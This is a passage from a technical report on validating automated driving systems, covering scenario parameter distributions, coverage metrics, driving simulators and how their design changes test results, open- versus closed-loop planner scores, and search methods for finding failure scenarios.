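The distributions therefore have to describe how parameter values occur together. Many studies treat parameters as independent, because estimating a joint distribution takes far more data. Suppose 5% of cut-ins leave a gap of less than 10 metres and 5% have a closing speed above 10 m/s. If the two were independent, they would occur together in one cut-in out of 400. Drivers probably avoid pulling out just in front of a much faster car, so the real figure should be lower. Sampling the parameters independently would then put too many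 collisions in the test set that rarely happen and that no car could avoid.

The ranges also need a limit. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a system to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a review for the European safety assurance project SUNRISE, describes a method that counts a cut-in as foreseeable if its parameters lie within a range containing 99% of the fitted distribution. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) reports 2,992 cut-ins in just over 40,000 km of driving on German motorways, or about one every 13 km. At that rate, if 1% of cut-ins lie outside the range, a car still meets an "unforeseeable" one about every 1,300 km. If engineers instead set a separate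 99% range for each of four independent parameters, about 4% of cut-ins lie outside at least one range.

### What each source of scenarios misses

Driving logs are the best source for realistic distributions because they show how often each kind of cut-in happens. The StreetWise method searches logs for activities such as lane changes, extracts the scenarios around them and calculates their parameters. But dangerous events are rare in ordinary driving. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2025) calls this problem the "curse of rarity", a phrase taken from earlier researchers. StreetWise works from the list of objects that a car's perception software reported, since raw sensor data can take up a hundred times as much storage. Any pedestrian the software missed is therefore missing from the extracted scenario. Cameras on drones and at the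 roadside record more of the traffic around each vehicle, but only where they are deployed.

Crash records show which situations injure people. Euro NCAP traditionally chose its tests from accident studies, and it usually simplifies a crash to one car and one collision partner, although the original may have involved more road users. Crash records leave out conflicts that human drivers resolved in time, and they contain few crashes that only software would cause, such as a collision after a sudden stop for an object that isn't there.

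Experts can find hazards before they cause a crash. In HAZOP, they combine guidewords such as "late" or "more" with parts of the system. Applying "late" to pedestrian detection, for example, gives a scenario in which the car recognises someone after a delay. In STPA, they look for ways a control action could become unsafe. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) point out in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that STPA can produce a very large number of scenarios, few of which are edge cases. Expert analysis also doesn't show how often the scenarios occur, and it misses any combination that none of the experts thought of.

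Hodge and colleagues used one language model to write obstacle layouts for a simulated robot and a second to criticise them. The robot then attempted the revised layouts. If it crashed often or missed many of its targets, the program requested similar layouts, and otherwise it requested different ones. The whole system ran on a laptop and found more edge cases and hazards than the baseline methods. However, small language models tended to repeat a few themes, and a model that reviewed its own output approved it too readily.

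Vehicles in generated traffic may also move in ways that real vehicles cannot. Zhou and colleagues found that earlier surveys agreed that scenarios are hard to validate, because the field has no standard measures of their quality. Even a physically possible scene doesn't show how often it happens, so engineers who take a cut-in from a language model or a hazard analysis still need driving logs to estimate its exposure.

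### Values, pairs and full combinations

In 2015 Rob Alexander and colleagues at the University of York proposed that a useful coverage measure should be a percentage and that testers should be able to reach 100% in practice. The number of kilometres driven fails the first condition because it has no upper limit. The SUNRISE review by de Gelder and colleagues sorts coverage measures by these two conditions. It treats coverage as one of six types of scenario metric, alongside completeness (whether a description contains all necessary details), criticality, diversity, exposure and complexity.

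The simplest coverage measure is the share of attribute values that appear in at least one test. A domain might have ten attributes with four values each, such as four bands of gap size and four kinds of road surface. Four tests can include all 40 values, since each test uses one value of every attribute. Covering every combination would take 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 tests, or about two years of simulation at a minute per test.

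Combinatorial testing is a compromise between these extremes. It assumes that most failures depend on at most t particular values occurring together. With k attributes of v values each,

t-way coverage = (distinct combinations of t values in the tests) / (C(k, t) × vᵗ),

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t attributes. For pairs, ten attributes give 45 choices, each with 16 value pairs, so there are 720 pairs to cover. One test contains 45 of them. Covering all 720 therefore takes at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests.

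However, no set of exactly 16 tests can do it. Sixteen tests could cover every pair only if no pair were repeated, so each value of an attribute would appear in exactly four tests. Each test would then share each of its ten values with three other tests. These would all have to be different tests, because two tests that shared two values would repeat a pair. That would require 30 other tests, and there are only 15. Testers normally use a program that keeps adding tests containing as many uncovered pairs as possible. A few dozen tests are enough, although they include only about 0.003% of the complete combinations.

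A set that covers every pair of values will include a cut-in with a short gap and a high closing speed, but it may include one only on a dry road. To guarantee the same cut-in on a wet road, the engineers have to cover every combination of three values, which takes at least 64 tests. They should also remove impossible combinations from the total, such as a cut-in from the next lane on a road with only one lane, because otherwise the set can't reach full coverage.

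### Coverage of recorded driving

Engineers who take scenarios from driving logs have to check whether the logs contain everything in the design domain, and whether their scenario classes describe everything in the logs. In 2024, de Gelder and colleagues proposed four measures that address both points.

Tag coverage concerns the design domain. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in class C that have tag L, then

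tag coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of classes),

where the sum runs over every pairing of a tag with a class. The score is 100% if each tag occurs at least n times in each class. The other measures concern the logs. Time coverage is the share of recorded moments that fall within at least one scenario. Actor coverage is the share of relevant road users, such as all vehicles within a certain distance, that take part in at least one scenario. The last measure, actor-over-time coverage, also checks whether they take part in a scenario during the time when they are relevant.

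De Gelder and colleagues tried the measures on highD, a collection of vehicle movements that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles as the car under test and searched for ten scenario classes, using 18 tags for the types, positions and movements of vehicles.

| Measure | Result on highD |
|---|---|
| Tag coverage | 100% for n = 10, lower for large n |
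| Time coverage | About 75% |
| Actor coverage, vehicles ahead in the same lane | 100% up to 10 m away, lower beyond that |
| Actor-over-time coverage | Nearly the same for vehicles ahead in the same lane, generally a little lower for others |

For cut-ins alone, their counts give a tag coverage of 100% for n = 100 and 91% for n = 1,000. The shortfall comes mainly from cut-ins with another vehicle right beside the car. There were 161 with a vehicle on the left and 166 with one on the right. An engineer who wants statistics on cut-ins that leave no room to swerve would need to collect more of these. None of the 18 tags describes weather or light, so the scores don't measure how well the recordings cover different weather and lighting conditions.

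The missing 25% of time coverage was harmless, because at those moments no vehicle near the car was doing anything that the ten classes describe, and often there was no other vehicle. Adding a class called "no leading vehicle" would raise the score to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues warn that a class as broad as "driving on a motorway" would do the same without giving engineers any information about the traffic. Mistakes in the search can also raise the score, because a falsely detected cut-in still counts as a covered moment.

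### Exposure and the situations nobody has seen

Time coverage gives common situations more weight, because they take up more of the recording. Engineers can apply the same idea to a test set. If situation i makes up a share pᵢ of real driving, and cᵢ is 1 when the tests include it and 0 when they don't, then

exposure-weighted coverage = Σ pᵢcᵢ.

Suppose 80% of cut-ins happen on dry roads by day, 14% on dry roads at night, 5% on wet roads by day and 1% on wet roads at night. Testing only on dry roads covers two of the four situations but 94% of cut-ins. If a cut-in on a wet road is 20 times as likely to end in a crash as one on a dry road, the untested 6% accounts for more than half of the crashes. Such percentages come from recorded driving and differ between cities.

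This calculation needs a complete list of situations, which nobody has for real traffic. The SUNRISE review describes researchers who tried to work without one. They counted the distinct sequences of manoeuvres in their recordings and expected the count to level off as they added data. They did not know where it would level off, so they could not turn the count into a percentage.

The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and his wartime colleague Alan Turing, avoids this difficulty. If N observations include N₁ scenario types that occurred exactly once, then

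chance that the next observation is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / N.

To see why, suppose we remove one observation from the collection. Its type will be missing only if that observation was the sole example of it. If we repeat this for each of the N observations, a type will be missing N₁ times.

Suppose engineers sort 10,000 recorded cut-ins into types, and 60 of the types occur only once. The chance that the next cut-in is of a new type is about 0.6%, so the collection's exposure-weighted coverage is about 99.4%. A type that makes up 3 in 10,000 cut-ins would have had a 95% chance of appearing by now, so the missing 0.6% is probably spread across at least 20 rare types. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous those types are.

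The estimate also assumes that observations are independent and come from the same kind of driving as the next one. One long drive through snow can produce many similar cut-ins, so types that are rare overall appear more than once and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate depends, too, on how finely the engineers divide the types. It would be close to 100% if they recorded each gap to the micrometre, because practically no cut-in would repeat, and zero if they used a single type called "cut-in".

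### Coverage of a continuous range

Gap and speed vary continuously, so sorting them into bands means assuming that all the cut-ins in a band turn out alike. Tu, Suo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, developed a method without bands at Waabi, a self-driving company. Their method, GUARD, uses the results of past tests to predict the outcome everywhere in the range. A test passes if the car stays at least a set distance γ from everything else, in their experiments one metre. The procedure works as follows:

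1. Run 200 tests spread over the parts of the range where the outcome is most uncertain.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar tests have similar results. For every point θ in the range it gives an expected smallest distance μ(θ) and an uncertainty σ(θ).
3. Run the next test where 0.5σ(θ) − |μ(θ) − γ| is largest. This favours points where the model is uncertain or where the result is close to the boundary between passing and failing.
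4. Update the model and repeat until the budget of 1,000 tests is used up.
5. Mark a point as a pass if its probability of passing, Φ((μ(θ) − γ) / σ(θ)), is at least α, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Mark it as a fail if its probability of failing is at least α, and otherwise as unknown.

Coverage is the share of the range that the method marks as a pass or a fail. For example, if the model predicts that a cut-in will leave 1.6 metres, with an uncertainty of 0.8 metres, the probability of passing is Φ(0.75), or 77%. Tu and colleagues set α at 0.7 for their main comparison, so this cut-in would be marked as a pass and count as covered, despite a 23% chance of failure. With α at 0.95, it would be marked as unknown.

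The GUARD paper tested a motion planner in ten scenario classes with five parameters each. Three of the classes were cut-ins, one from the next lane, one from the hard shoulder and one by a vehicle that had just overtaken. The paper compared GUARD with older methods that divide each parameter into bands.

| Method | Coverage | Share of failures identified | Share of predicted passes that were failures |
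|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| All pairs | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| All triples | 92.4% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

Pairwise testing and GUARD differed by only two percentage points in coverage, but GUARD identified more than twice as many of the failures. Judged by coverage alone, the two methods would have seemed about equally good. GUARD still missed about 41% of the failures.

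The method can also compare versions of a planner. When Tu and colleagues made theirs more aggressive, the share of the range marked as failing rose from 18.5% to 24.0%, and the map showed which situations had got worse. In one, the new version changed lanes beside an on-ramp and hit a merging vehicle.

GUARD cannot yet handle parameters such as vehicle type, and it judges each test by a single measure of safety. It also relies on results changing smoothly across the range of parameter values. If a detector fails to detect the other vehicle only within a narrow band of angles, the failures will occupy a small region surrounded by passes, and the model may well predict passes there too.

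### Situation coverage for a drone in a mine

Alexander's group at York proposed situation coverage and has applied it to a drone that surveys an underground mine. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) describes the drone's situation with five questions that have two possible answers each: whether the route turns a corner, whether an obstacle blocks the path, whether a waypoint is close to a wall, whether the light is normal or absent, and whether a person is present. That gives 2⁵ = 32 situations. The program picks a situation at random, marks it in a grid, flies the drone through it in simulation and checks for collisions and for failure to slow down near people. Coverage is the number of situations tested divided by 32. If all situations are equally likely, random picking takes about 130 flights on average to reach 100%, because most of the later picks repeat earlier ones.

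In total darkness, the drone used its depth camera to fly some distance and turn a corner, then hit a bar. The team also used HAZOP guidewords to choose three faults to insert into the software, including a three-second delay in detecting people. Each fault led to a violation that the program caught. Three faults are few, and the grid doesn't include dust or dim light, although the team's full description of the mine does.

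A follow-up experiment tested whether the choice of test situations matters. In *Targeting the Right Situations*, Proma (2026) made five faulty versions of the flight controller and flew each in ten random situations and ten high-risk ones selected by expert rules. The high-risk situations tended to combine poor light with narrow tunnels. The random flights revealed the fault in 12 of 50 runs (24%), and the high-risk flights in 48 of 50 (96%). One of the five faults appeared in all ten of its high-risk flights but in none of its random ones.

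The number of flights was the same, so the choice of situations evidently had a large effect. But Proma gives no results for the correct controller in the high-risk situations. In the earlier study, the drone that crashed in the dark had no inserted fault, so some of the 48 detections may have come from conditions too hard for any version.

### From coverage to safety

A high coverage score is weak evidence that a system is safe, partly because it applies only to the attributes chosen for it. Before the Tempe crash, Uber could have tested every combination of speed, lighting and crosswalk layout without ever testing a person crossing where there was no crosswalk. The StreetWise report by de Gelder and colleagues distinguishes the operational design domain from the target operational domain, the conditions the car actually meets. Coverage of the operational design domain leaves out any conditions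 found only in the target operational domain.

Attributes also describe the world outside the car and leave out what happens in its software. In two cut-ins with the same gap, speed and weather, the detector may follow the other vehicle steadily in one and lose it for half a second in the other. Some coverage measures do take the software into account. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that the tests have activated. Parameter coverage counts a setting in a rule-based planner as covered if changing it alters the result of a scenario. *PhysCov* (2023) combines the vehicle's state with what its sensors detect in the area it can physically reach. But a set of tests can activate every neuron without ever combining a late detection with a slow response from the planner, as happened in Tempe.

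Passing one test doesn't show that a system is safe across a whole cell of the grid either. If the car fails in 10% of the cut-ins that belong to a cell, one random test has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence takes 29 consecutive passes, by the same calculation as for event-free miles. That comes to 928 flights for the drone's 32 situations and about 30 million tests for the million combinations of ten attributes. Common situations would need even more tests, because a 10% failure rate would be far too high for them.

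Defenders of coverage answer that the realistic alternative is mileage, which hides gaps that a coverage table makes obvious. The highD recordings contain 102,308 cases of steadily following another vehicle, but only 12 in which the car changed lanes in front of another vehicle while a third vehicle nearby was moving to the right. Recording another 40,000 km would double the total distance and add about a hundred thousand more of the common case, but only about a dozen of the rare one. The higher mileage would look more convincing, but the table would show that the rare case was still almost untested.

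This is a good argument for measuring coverage, especially when the score is low, because empty cells identify untested situations. A filled cell shows only that someone has tried the situation. Engineers can also use the table to decide where to send a recording car or which scenarios to simulate next. De Gelder and colleagues suggest using their measures this way, but they don't specify how high a score should be before a developer can stop.

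## How driving simulators work, and how the choice of simulator changes the result

Engineers run most scenarios in a simulator because closed-loop tests on real roads are expensive, risky and hard to repeat, as *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out. The simulator simulates everything outside the software under test, including the road, the other road users, the sensor data and the car's physical response. Any of these can differ from reality, so the same planner may pass a scenario in one simulator and fail it in another.

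### One step of a simulation

Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, set out the cycle for a scene with two cars, the one under test and another that might cut in ahead of it:

1. The simulator stores the position, heading and speed of the car under test, sₙ, and of the other car, aₙ.
2. It converts this state into the planner's input, oₙ. The input is either a list of objects with a map and a route, or camera images rendered from the car's current position.
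3. The planner produces a path, τₙ = π(oₙ). GTRS-Dense, the planner in their tests, outputs 40 points spaced 0.1 seconds apart.
4. The car follows the first K points of the path, which gives its next state, sₙ₊₁ = F(sₙ, first K points of τₙ). With K = 5, it drives half a second of a four-second plan.
5. The other car moves for the same half second, aₙ₊₁ = G(aₙ, its path, its target speed).
6. The new positions become the starting state for the next cycle. A 16-second run takes 32 cycles.

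Step 2 determines whether the test includes perception. If the simulator gives the planner a list of objects, perception doesn't run and the list is perfectly accurate, unless engineers add a perception error model. If the simulator produces images, perception runs, but the images may differ from what a real camera would record. Localization rarely runs in either case, because the simulator supplies the car's exact position.

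Step 4 often leaves out the car's own control module too. Many simulators use the same built-in controller for every planner, and a simple model of the car's motion. For example, a poster by Tonderski on the simulator NeuroNCAP shows a standard controller connected to a "bicycle" model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. Such models usually ignore skidding, so a planner may pass a test on a simulated wet road because the simulated car has grip that a real car wouldn't have.

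### Types of simulator

In log replay, the other road users repeat movements recorded on a real road. Their behaviour is realistic as long as the car under test drives much as the recorded car did. If the test car brakes earlier, the vehicle behind may drive into it. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this often happens to cautious planners in AlpaSim, an NVIDIA simulator that replays traffic in 433 clips of 20 seconds each.

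With scripted traffic, engineers write the road users' movements or the rules they follow. In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) used CARLA, a simulator that draws the scene with a video-game engine. They placed a scripted vehicle in front of the car at simulated roadworks so that it hid the signs and barriers. Scripts can repeat a situation exactly, but scripted drivers vary less than real ones, and a planner can learn the patterns in a small set of scripts.

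In learned reactive traffic, a network trained on recordings chooses each road user's next movement from the current scene, so a vehicle can slow down when the car under test pulls out in front of it. But recordings contain few near-crashes, so these reactions are probably least reliable in the situations testers most want to study.

Other simulators reconstruct a street in three dimensions from recorded camera and lidar data, then render it from positions the recording car never occupied. The images look realistic near the recorded path and get worse further away. Traffic can be replayed or scripted. HUGSIM, one such simulator, inserts scripted vehicles in 81% of its scenarios, and in a quarter of all scenarios it steers one of them at the car being tested. *NeuroNCAP*, by Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, used reconstructed scenes to stage conflicts modelled on Euro NCAP's tests. According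 to Gao and colleagues, the planners UniAD and VAD collided in 89% and 93% of the NeuroNCAP runs.

A generative world model is a network that produces the next frames of video from earlier frames and the car's movement, without a stored street. *CausalDrive* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. Some models need the future positions of all road users as an input, so those road users can't react to the car. Others predict the scene from the car's actions, but the predicted scene sometimes doesn't reflect those actions. The paper's own model starts from one front-camera image, the car's trajectory and a text prompt about how other drivers behave, and it generates 12.4 frames a second. It doesn't yet produce side or rear views. Because the output is only video, a tester has to estimate from the images whether a collision happened.

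| Type of simulator | Modules that usually run | What the simulator supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay with object lists | Prediction, planner | True positions of the car and all objects |
| Scripted traffic | Prediction, planner, and perception if the simulator renders sensor data | The car's position, and the object list if perception doesn't run |
| Learned reactive traffic | Prediction, planner | True positions of the car and all objects |
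| Reconstructed scene | Perception, prediction, planner | Rendered images, the car's position, often the controller |
| Generative world model | Perception, prediction, planner | Generated images; in CausalDrive, the car follows its planned path directly |

These types overlap, since AlpaSim combines reconstructed scenes with log replay. An end-to-end planner has no separate perception module to replace, so testing it requires a simulator that provides sensor data.

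### Why good open-loop scores can mislead

The traditional open-loop score is the average displacement error, the mean distance between the planned path and the path that the human driver took. Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners*, define it as

ADE = (1/H) Σ ‖p̂ₕ − pₕ‖,

where p̂ₕ and pₕ are the planned and recorded positions at point h, and H is the number of points. The formula gives the same score to a plan that drifts 50 centimetres towards the kerb and one that moves 50 centimetres away from it. It also ignores what happens next. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with its heading 2 degrees off moves 35 centimetres sideways every second, and it then has to plan from a position that no human driver reached in the training data.

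A planner can score well in open-loop tests without looking at the road. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a small network matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes using only the car's speed and acceleration. In most recorded driving, assuming that the car will continue its current motion is a good guess. *Driving on Memory* (2026) compared a camera-based planner with two baselines that had no cameras. The camera-based planner's lead was substantially larger in closed-loop tests on 14 scenes than in open-loop tests, although the closed-loop tests lasted no longer. After the first step of a closed-loop test, the planners no longer had the human driver's recorded motion to work from.

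NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, tries to improve open-loop testing without the cost of a full simulation. *NAVSIM* describes the approach as a middle ground. The planner sees real sensor data from one recorded moment and produces a four-second plan, and the benchmark checks what would happen if the car followed it while everyone else moved as recorded. The score is

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12,

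where NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, DAC whether it stays on the road, TTC whether it keeps enough time to a possible collision, EP its progress and C its comfort. A plan that causes a crash with another vehicle therefore scores zero, however close it is to the human path.

Wang and colleagues collected published results to test whether such scores predict closed-loop driving in Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 220 short routes and traffic that reacts to the car. Bench2Drive scores a car by multiplying the share of the route it completes by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 42%.

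Across seven planners, displacement error did not correlate significantly with driving score. UniAD had the smallest error (0.73 metres) but a driving score of only 37.7, while Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the best driving score (65.9). But with only seven planners, a rank correlation has to be stronger than about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

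The NAVSIM score did much better. Across eight planners, its rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90. The three lowest planners were the same in both rankings, but the order of the top five changed:

| Planner | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM collision part (NC) | NAVSIM progress part (EP) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
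| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |

The planner from *SafeDrive* (2026) was the best of the eight at avoiding collisions on NAVSIM but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution, saying that Bench2Drive penalizes driving too slowly. This explanation is doubtful because, in their own data, SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both scored higher in closed-loop driving. The version of the Bench2Drive rules they used for this comparison also reports slow driving separately from the driving score. Caution may still matter in other ways, for instance if the car never enters a gap in moving traffic.

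Some of the reversals may also be due to chance. The same planner's driving score can vary by about five points between runs, and SparseDriveV2 beat DriveSuprim by only six. The scoring rules matter just as much. The same Hydra-NeXt planner scores 65.9 if slow driving counts against it and 73.9 if it doesn't.

The eight planners differ in their networks, sensors and training data. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research which found that, within one family of designs, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fall together predictably as data and computing power increase, but that this relationship does not hold across families. An open-loop score is therefore more useful for comparing two sizes of the same planner than for choosing between rival designs.

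### A right-angle turn in three simulators

Gao and colleagues tested six published planners on 269 ordinary left and right turns from three simulators with reconstructed scenes (HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey). A planner failed if it left the road, caused a collision, missed the turn, got stuck or never reached the junction. Running a red light did not count as a failure.

In the three simulators, the six planners passed 36% of turns on average. On NAVSIM, the four planners with suitable results completed 86–95% of turns, even under a stricter rule. NAVSIM's turns are easier partly because the car is already turning at the start of about half the samples, so the planner only has to continue the turn.

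| Planner | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| AutoVLA | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| UniAD | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| Replay of the human drive | 100% | 89% | 88% |

Collisions with other vehicles accounted for only about a tenth of the failures. Small heading errors mattered much more. When Gao and colleagues rotated the car 4 degrees towards a planner's weaker side at the entrance to a junction, the planner failed between a fifth and a third of the turns it had previously passed. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. Correcting each plan by the car's heading error, which was typically less than 2 degrees, rescued 36 of 71 failed turns. A correction of the same size in a random direction rescued only 3.

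The planner called garage shows how such errors build up. Inside AlpaSim junctions, its path strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human driver's positions, and in 12% when it drove by itself. Training a planner on situations that arise from its own driving helps. Gao and colleagues trained a lane-keeping model partly in this way and raised its pass rate in AlpaSim from 19% to 76%. Without the examples from its own driving, the model's pass rate on turns was 9 to 15 percentage points lower in each simulator.

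A different planner came first in each simulator. WA-JEPA was best in HUGSIM but passed only 9% of the turns in AlpaSim. Planners also did best in the simulator their developers had used for training or reporting results. The five planners with such a simulator, including the one Gao and colleagues trained, had an average pass rate of 64% there and 36% in the other two simulators. The HUGSIM figures are the least certain, because its turns come from only 22 places, and only 4 of the 21 pairs of planners differed reliably.

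Technical details that seem unrelated to driving ability contributed to these differences. The planner trained by Gao and colleagues passed only half as many turns when Odyssey used a different controller. AlpaSim and Odyssey render a fixed set of cameras, so some planners received views built from cameras up to 2 metres from where their own would have been. HUGSIM's controller had a bug that made it misread the target heading, and a time limit on its calculations meant that the same run could end differently on a busy computer. Gao and colleagues corrected both faults before testing.

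An overall score can hide a weakness in turning. The planners garage and WA-JEPA both score 0.46 on HUGSIM, although WA-JEPA passes 68% of the turns and garage only 51%. The score depends mainly on the vehicles that HUGSIM inserts. A replay of the human drive can't swerve to avoid them, so its score drops from 0.88 in scenarios without them to 0.15 in scenarios with them.

Gao and colleagues also cite results on rarer events from NavSafe-∞, a benchmark that Yuxin Bao and colleagues published in 2026. It covers 28 kinds of safety-critical event, and *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes it as photorealistic and closed-loop. The best of 20 learned planners succeeded in 62% of cases, and a rule-based planner succeeded in 81%. According to Gao and colleagues, better open-loop scores did not reliably lead to better results there either. The 19-percentage-point gap is hard to interpret because simulators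 often give rule-based planners the true positions of other road users, while end-to-end planners have to work from images. If NavSafe-∞ did so, the gap measures the quality of perception as well as planning.

### How other vehicles look and react

Zhao and colleagues held the planner fixed and changed only the appearance of one other car. A recording usually shows a passing vehicle from one or two sides. If the simulator then makes that vehicle cut in or approach from a new direction, the simulated view includes parts the recording didn't capture, and a standard reconstruction shows them torn or missing. RECAST uses a generative network to build a complete car from a single image and replaces the flawed reconstruction with it.

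The test combined nine scenes from Waymo's public recordings with three movements of the other car (cutting in, approaching head-on and standing still) and two settings of distance and speed, for 54 runs. The simulator used the same invisible boxes to detect collisions each time, so only the images differed.

| How the simulator drew the other car | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|
| Street Gaussians, a standard reconstruction | 12 of 54 (22.2%) |
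| OmniRe, another standard reconstruction | 19 of 54 (35.2%) |
| Complete car from a general-purpose generator | 33 of 54 (61.1%) |
| Complete car from RECAST | 34 of 54 (63.0%) |

The difference between the first and last rows is 40.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 26 to 56. A tester who used the standard reconstruction would have blamed the planner for many collisions that disappeared when the other car looked whole. RECAST's improved generator did only slightly better than the general-purpose one.

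Zhao and colleagues did not compare the runs with real driving, so the higher figure isn't necessarily more accurate. Damaged cars can cause false alarms, which are failures that would not happen in reality. But the experimenters had removed all other traffic, and a single clean, complete car on an empty road may be easier to recognise than a car in a busy street. That could create false confidence, because the system might pass in simulation but fail in reality. The planner covered only about 17% of the intended route in both cases, so a run without a collision was not necessarily a good drive.

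How other vehicles react can change the result just as much. Yan and colleagues had the car under test force its way in front of other vehicles. If the other vehicle didn't slow down, they counted it as a false collision. The false collision rate was 100% under log replay, because recorded vehicles can't react. It was 87.5% in Vista, an earlier world model, and 18% in CausalDrive.

These rates exaggerate what the experiment measured. A vehicle that doesn't slow down won't always hit the car, and some real drivers refuse to give way, so a collision with one of them would not be false. The experiment also used the prompt "Polite" to get CausalDrive's result, and the same model can make drivers rush forward if the prompt asks for aggression. The experiment shows that a tester can control how other drivers behave, but the tester needs data from real traffic to choose the right mixture of polite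 and aggressive drivers.

Yan and colleagues also scored planners such as UniAD with a NAVSIM-style measure, and got 0.69 in DriveArena, 0.73 in DrivingSphere and 0.78 in CausalDrive. They take CausalDrive's higher score as evidence of realism because it suggests fewer false collisions. But the score would also be higher if the simulated drivers gave way too readily.

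## Searching for scenarios in which the system fails

If a planner fails in one cut-in out of 100,000, engineers who draw cut-ins at random need about 100,000 simulator runs on average to see one failure. A search can find a failure in far fewer runs because it uses the result of each run to choose the next scenario. A failure it finds counts against the system only if the scenario could really happen and the car had a fair chance of avoiding the crash.

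### Any failure, or the most likely one

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define two search problems. Let x stand for the disturbances in a run, meaning everything the tester can vary as it unfolds, such as another driver's braking, the wind or sensor noise. The simulator turns x into a course of events f(x), and ψ is the safety requirement. Falsification means finding any disturbances that break the requirement:

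find x such that f(x) violates ψ.

The other problem is to find the most likely failure:

find the x with the highest p(x) among all x for which f(x) violates ψ,

where p(x) describes how probable the disturbances are in real operation. Engineers estimate it from recorded data or expert judgement.

Falsification suits early development, when almost any failure may reveal a bug. With a mature system, it can produce failures that nobody can do much about. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, as Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. Looking for the most likely failure makes the search less likely to return such cases, but it requires a believable p(x).

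### Turning a requirement into a number

A simple pass or fail gives a search no direction, because a run that misses a cyclist by ten centimetres and one that misses by ten metres both count as passes. Engineers therefore often write requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about measured quantities over time. The rule "never closer than 2 metres" becomes

□ (d(t) − 2 ≥ 0),

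where □ means "always" and d(t) is the distance in metres to the nearest road user. Its robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies the rule, is

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 2).

Suppose a rule requires the car to stay at least 2 metres from a cyclist, and let ρ be the smallest distance between them, in metres, minus 2. If the car passes the cyclist at distances of 4.0, 2.6, 2.3 and 3.1 metres, ρ is 0.3. If the smallest distance is 1.5 metres, ρ is −0.5 and the car has broken the rule. The search minimises ρ and succeeds when ρ falls below zero.

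More complicated rules follow the same pattern. "Always" and "and" take the minimum of their parts, while "eventually" and "or" take the maximum. A car in a traffic queue would break the 2-metre rule constantly, so engineers might apply it only above 5 metres per second:

ρ = min over t of max(5 − v(t), d(t) − 2).

This formula compares a speed with a distance, so the units affect which scenarios look dangerous. Corso and colleagues warn that the quantity with the largest values can dominate the result. A common remedy is to divide each quantity by a typical value first.

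### Searching over scenario parameters

Simulated annealing, one of the standard methods in the survey, works as follows:

1. Run a scenario x and calculate its cost c(x), for example its robustness.
2. Change x slightly to get x′, and run that.
3. If x′ breaks the requirement, stop.
4. If x′ is more dangerous than x, continue from x′. If it is safer, continue from x′ only with probability exp(−β(c(x′) − c(x))), and otherwise go back to x.
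5. Repeat from step 2.

With β = 2, the search has a 37% chance of accepting a scenario that is 0.5 metres safer than the current one. Accepting safer scenarios helps it leave a region that contains no failures but where every small change makes the scenario safer.

A genetic algorithm randomly changes a population of scenarios, runs them, and keeps the highest-scoring ones for the next round. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, used one to test the planner of Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source automated driving system. Apollo's planner assigns each moment to one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or turning right at a traffic light. Kim and colleagues read the code to see which scenes can follow each other, and combined these transitions with different movements of one other vehicle. The genetic algorithm then varied that vehicle's position, manoeuvre and starting speed.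 Its score combined the distance between the two vehicles, the Apollo car's distance from the lane centre, and the Apollo car's heading error.

In 20,635 test cases the search found 520 hazardous behaviours, which Kim and colleagues traced to 15 causes.

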